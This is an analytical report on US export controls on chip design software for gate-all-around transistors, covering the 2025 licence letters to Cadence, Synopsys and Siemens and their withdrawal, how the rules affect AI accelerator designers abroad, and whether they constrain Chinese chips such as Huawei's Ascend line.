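Prosecutors cited an email that a sales manager in China sent a few months after the listing. The manager told colleagues to use the alias in English and to write the university's name only in Chinese characters, because the subject was too sensitive. BIS counted 56 violations between 2015 and 2020, involving design hardware, design software and licensed circuit blocks. Cadence also transferred products without a licence to Phytium, a chip company with close ties to the university.

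Most ordinary companies in China could have bought the same software without a licence. The offence, which predates 3D006, depended on who the customer was, and the customer's identity was hidden. The case therefore offers little guidance on how BIS would treat a supplier that misjudged whether a nanosheet tool was "specially designed". But the size of the settlement gives EDA companies a strong reason to turn down doubtful Chinese orders, including some legal ones.

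### Four cases

The table below applies the rules in force in early December 2026 to a Chinese logic chip designer that is not on the Entity List and that BIS has not approved as a chip designer.

| Chip and place of manufacture | Design software | Other main rules |
|---|---|---|
| FinFET, made abroad | No licence for ordinary 3D991 tools | The foundry must presume that the chip is a 3A090.a accelerator, so it needs a licence or an exception to deliver it. If the design really exceeds the limits, sending out the layout also needs a licence. |
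| FinFET, made in China | Licence for any EDA software if the supplier knows the purpose; BIS generally presumes denial | Controls on chipmaking machines limit what the foundry can produce. |
| Gate-all-around, made abroad | Licence for 3D006 tools, with a general policy of approval for civil users and uses; none for ordinary tools | 3E905 restricts know-how. The foundry must apply the same presumption as for a FinFET chip. |
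| Gate-all-around, made in China | Licence for any EDA software if the supplier knows the purpose; the presumption of denial overrides the milder policy for 3D006 | 3E905 restricts know-how for both the designer and the foundry, and controls on chipmaking machines also apply. |

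## What happened when the United States restricted most design software for China in 2025?

For about six weeks in 2025, the three leading EDA suppliers needed a licence to send China even the ordinary design tools that 3D006 does not cover. BIS imposed the requirement by letter starting May 23 and withdrew it on July 2, while the United States and China were settling a dispute over tariffs and rare earths.

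### The letters

BIS can privately tell a company that certain exports need a licence by sending it an "is informed" letter. The letter binds only the company that receives it, and BIS doesn't have to publish it or invite comments. The terms of the 2025 letters became public mainly because the suppliers disclosed them.

Cadence described the restrictions in its July 2025 quarterly report. It needed a licence to export, re-export or transfer any EDA software or technology classified under 3D991 or 3E991 if a party to the transaction was in China, or was a Chinese "military end user" anywhere in the world. 3D991 covers ordinary design tools, and 3E991 covers technical information related to them. Neither entry covers tools specially designed for gate-all-around chips.

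BIS told Cadence that there was an "unacceptable risk" that the products would go to a military use or user in China, according to the law firm Kirkland & Ellis (2025). Cadence's sales to a military university gave BIS some grounds for concern, and the company was negotiating to settle that case in June 2025, while the new restrictions were in force. But the requirement applied to every customer in China, and BIS does not appear to have published evidence about the others.

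Siemens also heard from BIS on May 23, according to *A statement from Tony Hemmelgarn* (2025), by the head of the company's industrial software business. On May 28, the Financial Times reported that the Commerce Department had told EDA companies to stop supplying China. Cadence's shares closed down 10.7 percent that day and Synopsys's 9.6 percent, according to Reuters' *Trump tells US chip design software makers to halt China sales* (2025). Synopsys got its BIS letter on May 29.

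Synopsys published its quarterly results on the same day and said it had received no notice from BIS, as Techstrong.it reported. The letter arrived on May 29, and Synopsys (2025) suspended its financial forecasts within hours. Cadence left its forecasts unchanged, according to Schnitger Corp's *US government tells vendors to stop selling EDA in China* (2025).

### What the suppliers stopped

The letters required licences and did not prohibit sales outright. In practice, the suppliers had to stop deliveries and then apply for licences, because delivering without one would have been illegal.

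In an internal letter on May 30, Synopsys told its staff in China to halt sales and deliveries and take no new orders. *Synopsys halts China sales due to US export restrictions* (Free Malaysia Today, 2025), a Reuters report based on the letter, adds that the company had blocked Chinese customers from its support website. The halt also covered employees of global companies working at sites in China, so an American chipmaker's design team in Shanghai would have lost service too.

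*Major Chip Design Software Firms Block China Downloads* (Caixin, 2025) cites an employee of a Chinese chip design company who said that Cadence's software and Siemens' Calibre were unavailable on May 29, but that Synopsys's software could still be downloaded. Siemens confirmed on June 4 that it had restricted access to everything under the two classifications.

Mo and Goh of Reuters reported in June, citing one unnamed source, that Synopsys had resumed sales of some hardware and of licensed circuit blocks. The company had also restored its support website, with limits on documents about EDA software. Sales of its main design tools remained suspended, so the hardware and circuit blocks were of little use to a new customer.

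The partial return followed a phone call between Presidents Trump and Xi on June 5. Tom's Hardware's *Vital chipmaking software access restored to China* noted the timing but said it could be a coincidence. Another possible explanation is that Synopsys reread its letter and found that it could sell more than it had thought. The company had described its first, very broad reading as an initial interpretation, and some EDA hardware falls under a different classification, 3B991, which the letters to Cadence and Siemens did not cover.

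### What Chinese designers could still use

TechNode (2025) reported that Chinese users could keep using the design software they had already licensed, but that maintenance and updates would stop when their contracts ended.

TrendForce's *Synopsys Reportedly Resumes Limited Sales in China* (2025), citing the Chinese technology site Mydrivers, says that Synopsys's contracts usually run for two to three and a half years and that the company issues a new licence key each year. Mydrivers concluded that Chinese customers could keep using the software at least until their contracts expired. They could also keep using circuit blocks they had already downloaded, but could not download new ones.

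That conclusion is probably too optimistic, because the restrictions applied to new license keys as well as to the software. Without a new key, a customer's tools would stop working when the current key expired, regardless of the contract. A company that had renewed in April 2025 would have had most of a year left, while one due to renew in June could have lost the use of its tools almost immediately.

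If renewal dates are spread evenly over the year, about 11 percent of customers with yearly keys would need to renew during a 40-day restriction (40 ÷ 365). Half would need to renew within six months, and all of them within a year. None of the news reports describes a Chinese company whose tools stopped working because it couldn't renew its key, so it is unclear whether suppliers withheld keys.

Even designers with working license keys immediately lost access to bug fixes and most or all of their access to the supplier's engineers. These losses matter most near the end of a project, when a team is correcting its layout to meet a foundry's latest rules and may need a newer version of a checking program.

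### Rare earths and the withdrawal

In April 2025, China retaliated against new American tariffs by suspending exports of certain rare earths and the magnets made from them. Carmakers, aerospace manufacturers and military contractors depend on these materials. The two governments agreed to a tariff truce in Geneva in May, but American officials thought Beijing was approving rare earth exports too slowly. Trivium China's *US lifts ban on EDA software sales to China* (2025) describes the restrictions on design software as a response to those delays, and says that talks in London in June did not immediately end the restrictions.

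On June 27, China's commerce ministry said that the two countries had confirmed a framework under which China would review export applications for controlled items and the United States would cancel "corresponding restrictive measures". On July 2, BIS told the EDA suppliers that the licence requirement no longer applied. It also lifted a licence requirement on exports of ethane, a gas used to make plastics. Synopsys said that day that it was restoring access, and on July 3 Hemmelgarn announced that Siemens had restored full access and resumed sales and support.

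The exchange itself is well documented. Bloomberg Law's *Chip Design Software Makers Win US Reprieve in China Trade Deal* (2025) reported that the two governments were carrying out a trade deal, which fits the Chinese ministry's statement and the simultaneous easing of restrictions on ethane.

American officials' intentions in May are less certain. The only reason given in the disclosed letters is military use. The main testimony for a bargaining motive comes from an unnamed person familiar with discussions inside the US government. Reuters quoted this person in Oman Observer's *US lifts curbs for chip design software due to trade war truce* (2025) as saying, "The US have escalated to de-escalate." The person said Washington had restricted many more products to make China back down on rare earths, and expected a return to the position of February and March.

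The way the restrictions ended supports this account. BIS does not appear to have announced any new finding about military use when it withdrew them, and the same Chinese customers could buy the same tools again within days. If officials had considered the military risk unacceptable, they would have had little reason to drop the whole requirement in a trade settlement. Some officials may have been worried about military customers while others were looking for something to trade.

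The EDA restrictions' contribution to China's concession is harder to determine, because Washington had also suspended licences for nuclear power equipment and for jet engines for China's C919 airliner, and was negotiating over tariffs at the same time. China might have made the same concession without the EDA letters. In the exchange, the United States gave up only the measures it had imposed in May, so it gained no lasting limit on Chinese chip design.

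China also had some leverage over the EDA industry. Synopsys needed approval from China's antitrust regulator to buy Ansys for $35 billion, and TrendForce cites a Financial Times report that the regulator delayed its decision while the restrictions were in force. Synopsys completed the purchase in July 2025, after BIS had withdrawn the restrictions.

Some older restrictions stayed in force, including the December 2024 rule on design software for advanced chips made in China. *Chinese Chipmakers See Relief as US Lifts EDA Tool Curbs* (Ning, 2025) reported that companies on the Entity List still needed licences. It also reported that the relief applied only to chips at 28 nm and above, but the suppliers' statements contain no such limit.

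### Revenue from China

The suppliers' accounts show a clear but modest effect at Cadence and a larger, less clear one at Synopsys, whose figures come from Synopsys' *Segment Disclosure*:

| Company and period | Revenue from China | Change from a year earlier | Share of company revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cadence, January to March 2025 | $139 million | +19% | 11% |
| Cadence, April to June 2025 | $121 million | −6% | 9% |
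| Synopsys, year to October 2024 | $990 million | +16% | 16% |
| Synopsys, year to October 2025 | $814 million | −18% | 12% |

Cadence blamed its decline mainly on the licence requirement, which reduced its software deliveries. If its Chinese revenue had grown by 19 percent again, it would have reached about $152 million, $31 million more than the actual figure. This difference is about 2.4 percent of the company's revenue for the quarter. The estimate is rough because hardware sales vary a lot between quarters and some customers may only have postponed their orders.

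Cadence more than made up the difference elsewhere. Its total revenue grew by 20 percent in the quarter, and it raised its forecast for the year.

Quarterly revenue also understates how much business stopped. Cadence recognised 73 percent of its revenue over time that quarter, so a subscription sold in 2024 could still add to revenue in June 2025. Cadence's *Form 10-K*, filed in February 2026, warns that a drop in orders in one period can reduce revenue in later periods.

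Synopsys's revenue from China was already down 29 percent from a year earlier in the results it published the day before its letter arrived, according to Visible Alpha's *Synopsys to see China revenue drop 16% YOY amid US export curbs*. The restrictions on Synopsys lasted 34 days, or 9 percent of its financial year. Even if it had earned nothing in China on those days, that would explain only about half of the 18 percent fall in its China revenue that year. The rest must have other causes, such as the older restrictions, weaker demand and customers who stayed away after July. The 2025 figure also includes some revenue from Ansys, so the underlying fall was larger.

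Before withdrawing its outlook, Synopsys had forecast revenue of $1.76 billion to $1.79 billion for the quarter to July 2025, according to Hart's Dow Jones report, *Synopsys Scraps Outlook on Chinese Export Restrictions*. Its actual revenue was $1.74 billion. Chang and Chen, in *Synopsys' IP business underperforms in 3QFY25, announces 10% workforce reduction*, cite both the export restrictions and difficulties with important foundry customers, so the shortfall cannot be attributed to the restrictions alone. Synopsys issued new forecasts that September, conditional on no further changes to export controls.

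Synopsys's total revenue had risen to $2.48 billion by the quarter to July 2026, up 42 percent from a year earlier (Chang, 2026, *Synopsys lifts 3QFY26 sales, raises full-year outlook*). Much of that growth came from owning Ansys for the whole quarter, and the total does not show how sales in China have changed. Synopsys still wants Chinese business. In October 2026 the Chinese technology site IT Home, citing Nikkei Asia, reported that the company was exploring partnerships with Chinese AI laboratories to build AI design tools for China.

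### A short interruption to long projects

The episode showed how dependent Chinese designers were on three suppliers. Within a week, one US agency stopped most new supplies of their main tools, without publishing a rule or asking any other country to agree. This gave China's government a reason to want the restrictions lifted and Chinese companies a reason to look for alternatives. The Wire China reported that the short ban had benefited domestic developers.

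The 40-day restriction provides little evidence of how a lasting one would affect a chip's development. Designing an advanced processor commonly takes more than a year, followed by months of manufacturing. Forty days is about 7 percent of an 18-month project, and a team with installed tools and valid keys could have worked through most of the restriction. Even a team that lost all 40 days could have recovered some of them by working on its RTL or tests first. Any delay to a finished product would be hard to distinguish from ordinary delays in design and manufacturing.

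If the restriction had lasted two years, yearly license keys would have expired, and old versions of the tools would no longer have matched the foundries' newest processes. Customers would also have had time to switch to Chinese software or pirated copies, which hardly anyone could do in six weeks. The harm would therefore not have grown in proportion to the length of the restriction, so multiplying Cadence's lost revenue by the number of months would give a poor estimate of it.

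The episode also did not test the effect of 3D006, because gate-all-around tools needed a licence for China before May 23 and after July 2. A Chinese company designing a nanosheet accelerator had the same difficulty getting them throughout. The episode changed only its access to the ordinary programs it also needed, such as RTL simulators.

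## How does the control affect AI chip designers outside China?

Most AI chip designers outside China can get gate-all-around tools either without a licence or with some extra paperwork. Their choices therefore show how much the new transistor is worth to a company that is free to use it, and how much trouble the control causes for companies it wasn't aimed at.

### Accelerators on sale in 2026

AMD has already moved part of its main accelerator, the Instinct MI455X, to nanosheets. AMD's product page gives its launch date as July 23, 2026, and lists two TSMC processes for it: 2 nm, which uses nanosheets, and 3 nm, which uses FinFETs. Designers who mix processes usually put the arithmetic units on the newest one and the connections to memory and other chips on an older, cheaper one, and AMD has probably done the same.

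Nvidia still uses FinFETs. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in a March 2026 keynote that Rubin systems were in full production and that the next version, Rubin Ultra, was "taping out", meaning its finished layout was going to the factory (NVIDIA, 2026). Both use TSMC's 3 nm process, according to TweakTown.

| Accelerator | Process | Transistor | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD MI455X | TSMC 2 nm and 3 nm | Nanosheet and FinFET | Launched July 2026 |
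| Nvidia Rubin | TSMC 3 nm | FinFET | In production by March 2026 |
| Nvidia Rubin Ultra | TSMC 3 nm (reported) | FinFET | Taping out in March 2026 |
| Amazon Trainium3 | 3 nm | FinFET | Released December 2025 |
| Microsoft Maia 200 | TSMC 3 nm | FinFET | Announced January 2026 |
| Nvidia Feynman | TSMC A16 (reported) | Nanosheet | Expected in 2028 |

Google publishes less about how it makes its accelerators, called TPUs, so it is harder to tell which kind of transistor they use. Samsung makes the Groq LP30, a chip Nvidia sells for running AI models. Samsung offers both FinFET and gate-all-around transistors, but Groq chose Samsung's 4 nm FinFET process in 2023, so the LP30 probably uses FinFETs too.

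The claim that Nvidia will make Feynman on TSMC's A16 process comes from the Taiwanese newspaper DigiTimes, not from Nvidia. If the report is right, Nvidia will skip TSMC's 2 nm generation. A16 adds backside power delivery to nanosheet transistors, which are a gate-all-around design. Feynman is due in 2028, and design work has to start long before then, so Nvidia's engineers are very likely using gate-all-around tools already.

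AMD and Nvidia are American companies that get their design software under the same rules, so licensing can't explain why one is adopting nanosheets about two years before the other. Cost, factory capacity and the risk of a new process are more likely reasons.

### What the first nanosheet processes offer

Each foundry compares its first nanosheet process with one of its own FinFET processes:

| Nanosheet process | Compared with | Speed at the same power | Power at the same speed | Density |
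|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung 3 nm, first version | Samsung 5 nm | 23% higher | Up to 45% lower | About 19% higher (16% less area) |
| TSMC 2 nm | TSMC's improved 3 nm | 10–15% higher | Up to 30% lower | More than 15% higher |
| Intel 18A | Intel 3 | Up to 15% more performance per watt | Not given separately | Up to 30% higher |

These figures do not allow a fair comparison between foundries, because Samsung measured its process against an older generation, which makes the gain look larger, and Intel introduced backside power at the same time. A designer can take the listed speed gain, the listed power reduction or some of each, but not both in full.

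TSMC's A16 process is 8 to 10 percent faster than an improved version of its 2 nm process, or uses 15 to 20 percent less power, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Reportedly The First & Only Customer For TSMC’s Bleeding-Edge A16 Process*. Both processes use nanosheets, so the gain must come from other changes, probably in large part from backside power.

In 2025, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang said he expected gate-all-around transistors to improve performance by roughly 20 percent, TechSpot reported.

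### Power, memory and packaging

A 30 percent cut in energy per operation lets an accelerator with a fixed power budget do about 1.4 times as much work, but only if all of its power goes to the circuits that improved. Memory, the links between chips and the power supply take a share too, and a new logic process does little for them. If their energy per operation stays the same:

throughput compared with before = 1 ÷ (1 − share of power affected × saving)

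If the improved circuits use 60 percent of the total power, cutting their use by 30 percent allows 1 ÷ (1 − 0.6 × 0.3), or about 1.22, times as much work for the same total power. If their share is 40 percent, the result is about 1.14. Both shares are illustrative, and the first result may be close to Huang's 20 percent by coincidence.

For some kinds of work, the gain is close to zero because the arithmetic units are idle much of the time for lack of data. AMD lists a peak of 20.1 quadrillion 8-bit operations a second for the MI455X and a memory bandwidth of 23.3 trillion bytes a second. That is about 860 operations per byte read from memory, and a program that does fewer leaves arithmetic units idle.

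A language model that is writing an answer does far fewer operations per byte read from memory than the MI455X can perform. To produce each token (a word or part of a word), the chip has to read the model's weights, the numbers that it learned in training. An 8-bit weight takes up one byte, and the chip uses it for only two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Operators therefore handle many requests together, so that the chip reads each weight once and uses it for all of them. To keep the MI455X fully busy, they would need about 430 requests at a time, and more in practice, because each request also has its own data to read. With 100 requests, the arithmetic units would be busy less than a quarter of the time, and the chip would need faster memory, rather than faster transistors, to produce tokens more quickly.

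Training a model, or reading a long prompt, involves many more operations per byte, so the new transistors matter more there.

Packaging can also add more transistors than a new process does. Nvidia's H100, from 2022, has 80 billion transistors. Its Blackwell chip, announced in 2024, has 208 billion, 2.6 times as many, although TSMC makes both on closely related versions of the same FinFET process. Most of the increase came from joining two large pieces of silicon in one package. By comparison, the move to 2 nm fits a little over 15 percent more transistors in the same area.

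AMD's MI455X relies on its memory, architecture and surrounding system as well as its transistors. Its package has 12 stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which hold 432 gigabytes in total, and ServeTheHome describes its architecture as AMD's biggest redesign of a server GPU in over a decade. AMD sells the chip as part of Helios, a complete rack of processors, accelerators and networking that went into production in the summer of 2026, according to ITPro's *AMD Advancing AI 2026* (2026).

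Huang made a much larger claim for this approach in the 2026 keynote. He said redesigning chips, networks and software together would raise the output of a one-gigawatt data centre from 2 million to 700 million tokens a second within two years, a 350-fold increase. This is a sales pitch, and the figure probably reflects the most favourable conditions. But the GPUs in those systems use FinFETs, so any real gain does not depend on gate-all-around transistors in the GPU.

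### Japan and India

Preferred Networks, a Japanese AI company, chose Samsung's 2 nm nanosheet process for an accelerator in 2024. Its software suppliers do not need an American licence to send it controlled tools, because Japan is in Country Group A:1.

India is also in this group. It joined the Wassenaar Arrangement in December 2017, and BIS's *U.S.-India Major Defense Partners* (2018) removed the licence requirement for India in national security column 2, which BIS later used for 3D006. This was four years before the control on design software, so Indian customers have never needed a licence under that control on national security grounds. American companies also benefit, because Nvidia, AMD and others employ thousands of chip engineers in India.

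### Taiwan and Israel

To export the software to Taiwan or Israel, a supplier needs a licence unless it uses the Strategic Trade Authorization (STA) exception. BIS seems to have kept STA available on purpose, because the 2022 rule (Federal Register, 2022) removed the exception for some gas turbine technology but not for 3D006.

The requirement still applies when the chip designer is American-owned. Nvidia has a large chip design centre in Israel, and an EDA supplier that sends a gate-all-around tool there must follow the same steps as it would for an Israeli start-up.

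The burden of STA on the exporter is mostly paperwork. BIS estimates that using a licence exception takes 1.5 hours per submission on average, compared with about half an hour to fill in a licence application. But a licence applicant then has to wait. American rules give the agencies up to 90 days to decide or refer the case to the president, and the clock stops while they wait for more information from the applicant. For a design team with a fixed date at the foundry, an extra hour of paperwork is better than that wait.

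A company with offices in several countries also has to keep track of where each copy of a tool is and who can use it. For example, a Taiwanese designer that receives a tool under STA needs a licence to copy it to its own team in Shanghai, because that would be a re-export to China.

### The Gulf and Southeast Asia

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) moved into a more favourable country group on July 10, 2026. Until then, a supplier normally needed a licence to send a 3D006 tool to any customer there. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), a rule published in the Federal Register, made licence exception STA available to the country's government agencies, to listed American AI companies and their local subsidiaries, and to other companies that BIS approves by name.

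Approval for government agencies does not extend to companies that the government owns, so a state-owned chip designer would have to apply for its own approval. BIS also approved two Emirati AI companies to receive advanced AI chips without a licence, but an approval covers only what the company's entry on the list specifies. A company that can import accelerators without a licence might therefore still need one for the software to design them.

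BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740—Country Groups* does not put Saudi Arabia, Qatar or Malaysia in any of the groups that qualify for STA. Suppliers have to apply for a licence for customers there, under a policy that generally favours approval. A supplier can therefore send a nanosheet tool to a design team in Singapore once the STA paperwork is complete, but has to wait for a licence decision before sending the same tool to a team in neighbouring Malaysia.

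The Malaysian team could reduce the problem by using the tool on a server in the United States, since BIS does not regard remote use in itself as an export. It could also write and test the RTL with ordinary software and leave the layout to colleagues in another country. Large companies already divide work between offices this way. A start-up with one office has less choice, but it could pay a design-service company to do the layout.

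For small designers in Southeast Asia, the foundry rules are probably a bigger obstacle than 3D006. Since January 2025, foundries have had to presume that any FinFET or nanosheet logic chip is a restricted accelerator. Since November 2026, they have been unable to use a transistor count to show otherwise for designers in Malaysia or Singapore.

### Teams with Chinese engineers

The rules on foreign nationals cover only a tool's source code, so they mainly affect the companies that write the software. According to the eCFR's *License Exception Strategic Trade Authorization (STA)*, STA can also cover the release of source code to some foreign employees. A company may therefore be able to use it for an Israeli or Taiwanese programmer, but not for a Chinese one, because China is outside the groups that qualify.

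Know-how for making gate-all-around chips falls under a separate entry, 3E905, introduced in September 2024. BIS issued a general licence at the same time that lets companies keep sharing this know-how with foreign employees and contractors they already had. *Comments of the Semiconductor Industry Association* (2024), from the American chip industry's trade group, describes the practical difficulties. Companies must send BIS annual reports and notify it within 30 days when certain employees leave, including those whose most recent citizenship is Chinese.

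SIA asked whether a company must also report an employee who stays but becomes an American citizen. It also noted that BIS's explanation limited part of the arrangement to people who already had access to the know-how on September 6, 2024, whereas the legal text mentioned only people the company already employed. The difference matters for an engineer who was working on FinFETs on that date and later wanted to move to a nanosheet project.

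These rules probably affect foundries more than accelerator designers. SIA describes 3E905 as covering process technology for use at a factory that produces wafers, the silicon discs on which foundries build chips. An Intel engineer who adjusts the steps that form the nanosheets works with this technology. An AMD engineer who arranges ready-made cells may never see it, though a team that works closely with a foundry on a new process could.

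The trade group's main argument was that the United States has too few qualified citizens and permanent residents to fill its technical chip jobs, so companies need to hire from abroad. The general licence does not cover a Chinese engineer hired after September 2024 for work that involves 3E905 know-how. The employer would need an individual licence or would have to give that engineer other work.

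A design office in China is a different case, because sending the tool there is an ordinary export. An American company could have its Shanghai engineers write and simulate RTL while engineers in the United States or India do the nanosheet layout.

### How many customers need a licence?

Export Compliance Daily reported the industry's 2022 estimate that 5,000 to 10,000 customers "could require a license". The figure covers every customer of the three leading EDA suppliers, including those in countries to which exports need no licence and those that will never design a nanosheet chip.

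The number of companies affected is probably far smaller. TSMC made chips for 534 customers in 2025 across all its processes, old and new. Some small designers reach TSMC through design-service companies and aren't in that total, and Samsung and Intel also have nanosheet customers. Even so, companies that design nanosheet chips probably number in the hundreds at most, and many of those are in the United States or in countries that need no licence.

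The wider exception that the industry wanted, Technology and Software under Restriction (TSR), requires a written promise from the customer. Synopsys supported it partly because its customers work across many countries. TSR would have made little difference in Japan or India, where no licence is needed, or in China, which doesn't qualify for it. It would have helped most in countries such as Malaysia, Saudi Arabia and Qatar, and it might have given suppliers in Taiwan and Israel a simpler alternative to Strategic Trade Authorization (STA).

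BIS allowed TSR for gallium oxide wafer-making know-how in the same 2022 rule, so it was not opposed to the exception in general. A likely reason for treating design software more strictly is that a customer can copy a program in seconds, and a broken promise would be hard to detect. But a customer who wanted to break a promise made under TSR could also break the one that STA requires.

The industry wrote its comments before the control took effect, so they are forecasts and don't show that anyone has had to wait. BIS predicted that the extra burden would be minimal, but its estimate counted the hours exporters spend on forms and records and left out the days they spend waiting for an answer. Because applications are confidential, a delay to a particular chip would normally become public only if the designer or its supplier disclosed it.

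The evidence of delays is better for the licensing system as a whole. Reuters reported in August 2025 that thousands of applications for exports around the world were stuck at BIS because of turmoil at the agency. The backlog covered all kinds of products, and it isn't clear whether it included any gate-all-around tools. But a general policy of approval doesn't much help a designer in Malaysia or Saudi Arabia if nobody processes the application.

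## Has the control held back AI accelerators designed in China?

A Chinese company that wants to make a gate-all-around accelerator needs design software for the new transistor, a process design kit (PDK) with standard-cell libraries, and a factory. The first obstacle is finding a factory, because no Chinese foundry appears to produce gate-all-around chips, and a foreign foundry needs an American licence to deliver an accelerator as fast as the ones China already makes. The software control has therefore probably done little to hold back Chinese accelerators so far.

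### Huawei's chips and SMIC's process

Huawei designs China's leading AI accelerators, the Ascend line. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that Huawei made 800,000 of them in 2025 and will make about 1.5 million in 2026. The 2026 output would have the computing power of about 880,000 Nvidia H100s, less than 4 percent of the computing power that Nvidia will produce.

SMIC makes the arithmetic part of the current Ascend 950 on its N+3 process, the most advanced in China. STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) took apart the Kirin 9030, a Huawei phone chip made on the same process, for *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?* They found FinFETs packed at 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre. That is slightly denser than TSMC's 6 nm process, at 107.7 million, but half as dense as the 3 nm FinFET process that Nvidia uses for Rubin. TechInsights'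 *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* also places N+3 well behind the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung.

Huawei's published roadmap keeps to SMIC's FinFET processes for at least the next generation, and probably for the one after it:

| Chip | Release | Process |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 2025 | 7 nm class, with many dies from TSMC |
| Ascend 950PR | Early 2026 | SMIC N+3 |
| Ascend 950DT | Planned for late 2026 | SMIC N+3 |
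| Ascend 960DT | Planned for early 2027 | SMIC N+3 |
| Ascend 960R | Planned for the third quarter of 2027 | SMIC N+3 |
| Ascend 970 | Planned for late 2028 | Probably SMIC N+4 |

Huawei originally expected to release the Ascend 960 in late 2027 (Caixin Global, 2025). In September 2026 it moved the 960DT forward by three quarters, according to the Russian trade publication Открытые системы (*В Huawei ускоряют выпуск мощных ИИ-чипов*, 2026). Huawei also admitted that supply could not keep up with demand (Peddie, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, 2026). Huawei would be unlikely to bring a chip forward by nine months if it were struggling with design, so the shortage seems to be in manufacturing. This evidence only covers FinFET design, though, because the 960 uses the same process as the 950.

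Other Chinese designers also use FinFETs, as far as outsiders can tell. Cambricon's MLU370 and Baidu's second Kunlun chip, both from 2021, and Biren's BR100, from 2022, were all 7 nm designs. The companies have since disclosed less about which factories they use, but Reuters' source said that some Chinese AI chip designers were still using TSMC's 7 nm process until November 2026. STEEL Team and colleagues report that SMIC is licensing N+2 and N+3 to another Chinese foundry, Hua Hong, on government orders. That could give Cambricon and Alibaba's chip arm, T-Head, more places to have chips made, though those chips would still use FinFETs.

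### Where the gap with Nvidia comes from

Nvidia's B300 can perform 13.5 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second, and Huawei's Ascend 950 can perform 2 quadrillion. Both chips use FinFETs, so gate-all-around transistors account for none of this nearly sevenfold gap. Nvidia's Rubin also uses FinFETs, so gate-all-around transistors won't account for Nvidia's lead in 2027 either.

Part of the gap comes from silicon area. The B300 has two dies (separate pieces of silicon) of about 850 square millimetres each, close to the largest size a factory can print, while the Ascend 950 has two of about 400 square millimetres each. This difference accounts for a factor of roughly two, and the rest comes from transistor density, circuit design, clock speed and power.

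Huawei's earlier 910C had much larger dies, of about 665 square millimetres. Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank them because it now depends on SMIC, whose process is less mature and leaves more defects. If defects fall at random, the share of dies without one is roughly:

share of good dies ≈ e^(−defects per cm² × area in cm²)

At an illustrative 0.2 defects per square centimetre, about 26 percent of the larger dies would work, compared with about 45 percent of the smaller ones. The factory's limits have therefore shaped the design, whatever software Huawei's engineers used.

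Memory is an even tighter limit. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before the United States restricted exports in December 2024. Epoch AI expects that stock to run out in 2026. Of the 1.5 million Ascend chips Epoch estimates for the year, only about 240,000 use Chinese HBM. Half of the 1.5 million are 950PRs, which probably use a slower kind of memory that is easier to get. Huawei sells this version for processing prompts, which needs less memory bandwidth than generating answers.

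The software that runs on the chips is also a problem. When the Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, it could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei engineers, and it went back to Nvidia chips. Better chip design tools would not have solved this problem.

Gate-all-around transistors could start to contribute to the gap in 2028, when Nvidia plans to release Feynman. Epoch AI expects Feynman to stack two layers of logic made on TSMC's A16 nanosheet process, for a combined density of more than 500 million transistors per square millimetre. The Ascend 970 would have about 137 million. But much of Feynman's advantage would come from the stacking and from finer wiring.

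### Which of the three is missing first?

Without extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, SMIC has to print its finest patterns in several passes with older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. Epoch AI expects this to keep SMIC at the equivalent of 5 nm until at least the end of the decade.

STEEL Team and colleagues outline how SMIC might keep advancing without EUV. A future N+4 process could reach about 138 million transistors per square millimetre with shorter standard cells and more closely spaced gates. N+5 could reach about 164 million by moving power wires and some contacts to the back of the chip. Both processes are hypothetical, but their density comes from layout and wiring rather than a new kind of transistor, so SMIC could keep improving for two generations without nanosheets.

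Samsung, TSMC and Intel have gate-all-around factories, but American rules limit what they can make for China. The Ascend 950 performs 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of 8,000 under the US performance test (1,000 × 8), above the 4,800 that puts a chip in the strictest tier. A foreign foundry would need a licence to deliver a chip that fast even if the designer had all the design software it wanted. A slower chip could stay below the limit, but gate-all-around transistors would then mainly save power, because the rule caps computing performance.

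China lacks a process design kit (PDK) for nanosheet transistors mostly because it lacks a factory that makes them, and a foundry bases its kit on measurements of its own transistors. Foreign foundries have nanosheet kits, but a layout for Samsung's process is of little use anywhere else.

The software is the only one of the three requirements that some Chinese companies might be able to get. The written policy for 3D006 favours civil buyers, but scrapping the control would not help Huawei, Cambricon or the other designers on the Entity List. Nor would it help SMIC, which the United States added to the list in December 2020.

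Design software could become the first thing a Chinese foundry lacks as it gets close to production. Work on a PDK starts about two years before production, so a foundry that hoped to produce nanosheet chips in 2030 would need working tools in 2028. But the December 2024 rule already restricts all American design software for advanced chips made in China, so 3D006 would not be the only obstacle.

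### Nanosheets in the laboratory

News emerged in September 2026 that the Institute of Microelectronics of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (IMECAS) had made nanosheet transistors with DUV machines. Olšan reports in *Čína má tranzistory, které by konkurovaly 3nm a 2nm procesu*, an article on a Czech technology site, that the transistors carried about 760,000 and 970,000 times as much current when on as when off.

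Those are good figures for a switch. At the lower ratio, a transistor that carries 50 microamps when on would leak about 66 picoamps when off. Ten billion of them would leak about two-thirds of an amp, which a processor can tolerate. But it is not known how small the transistors are or how many of them work. The institute seems to have made individual transistors rather than a test chip, while the two dies of an Ascend 950 have room for about 90 billion transistors at N+3's density.

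Wiring is another problem. 凤凰网's *DUV光刻机也能造3nm芯片！中科院GAA晶体管重大突破* (2026), an article by a technology outlet on a Chinese news portal, says the new design keeps its performance with wider spacing between transistors, which suits DUV machines. But the design doesn't help with the metal contacts or the lowest layer of wires, so a factory would still struggle to connect the transistors densely. The article presents the result as a theoretical route to 3 nm performance. In *China crafts working 3nm gate-all-around transistors without EUV*, Shilov (2026) writes that a Chinese 3 nm process is years away.

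The next stage would be a test chip with memory cells and simple circuits, and neither SMIC nor Huawei appears to have announced one with gate-all-around transistors. The institute's result also provides little evidence about the effect of the software control, because researchers can lay out a handful of transistors by hand or with simple drawing programs. They need the kind of software that 3D006 covers when they have to place and connect millions of cells.

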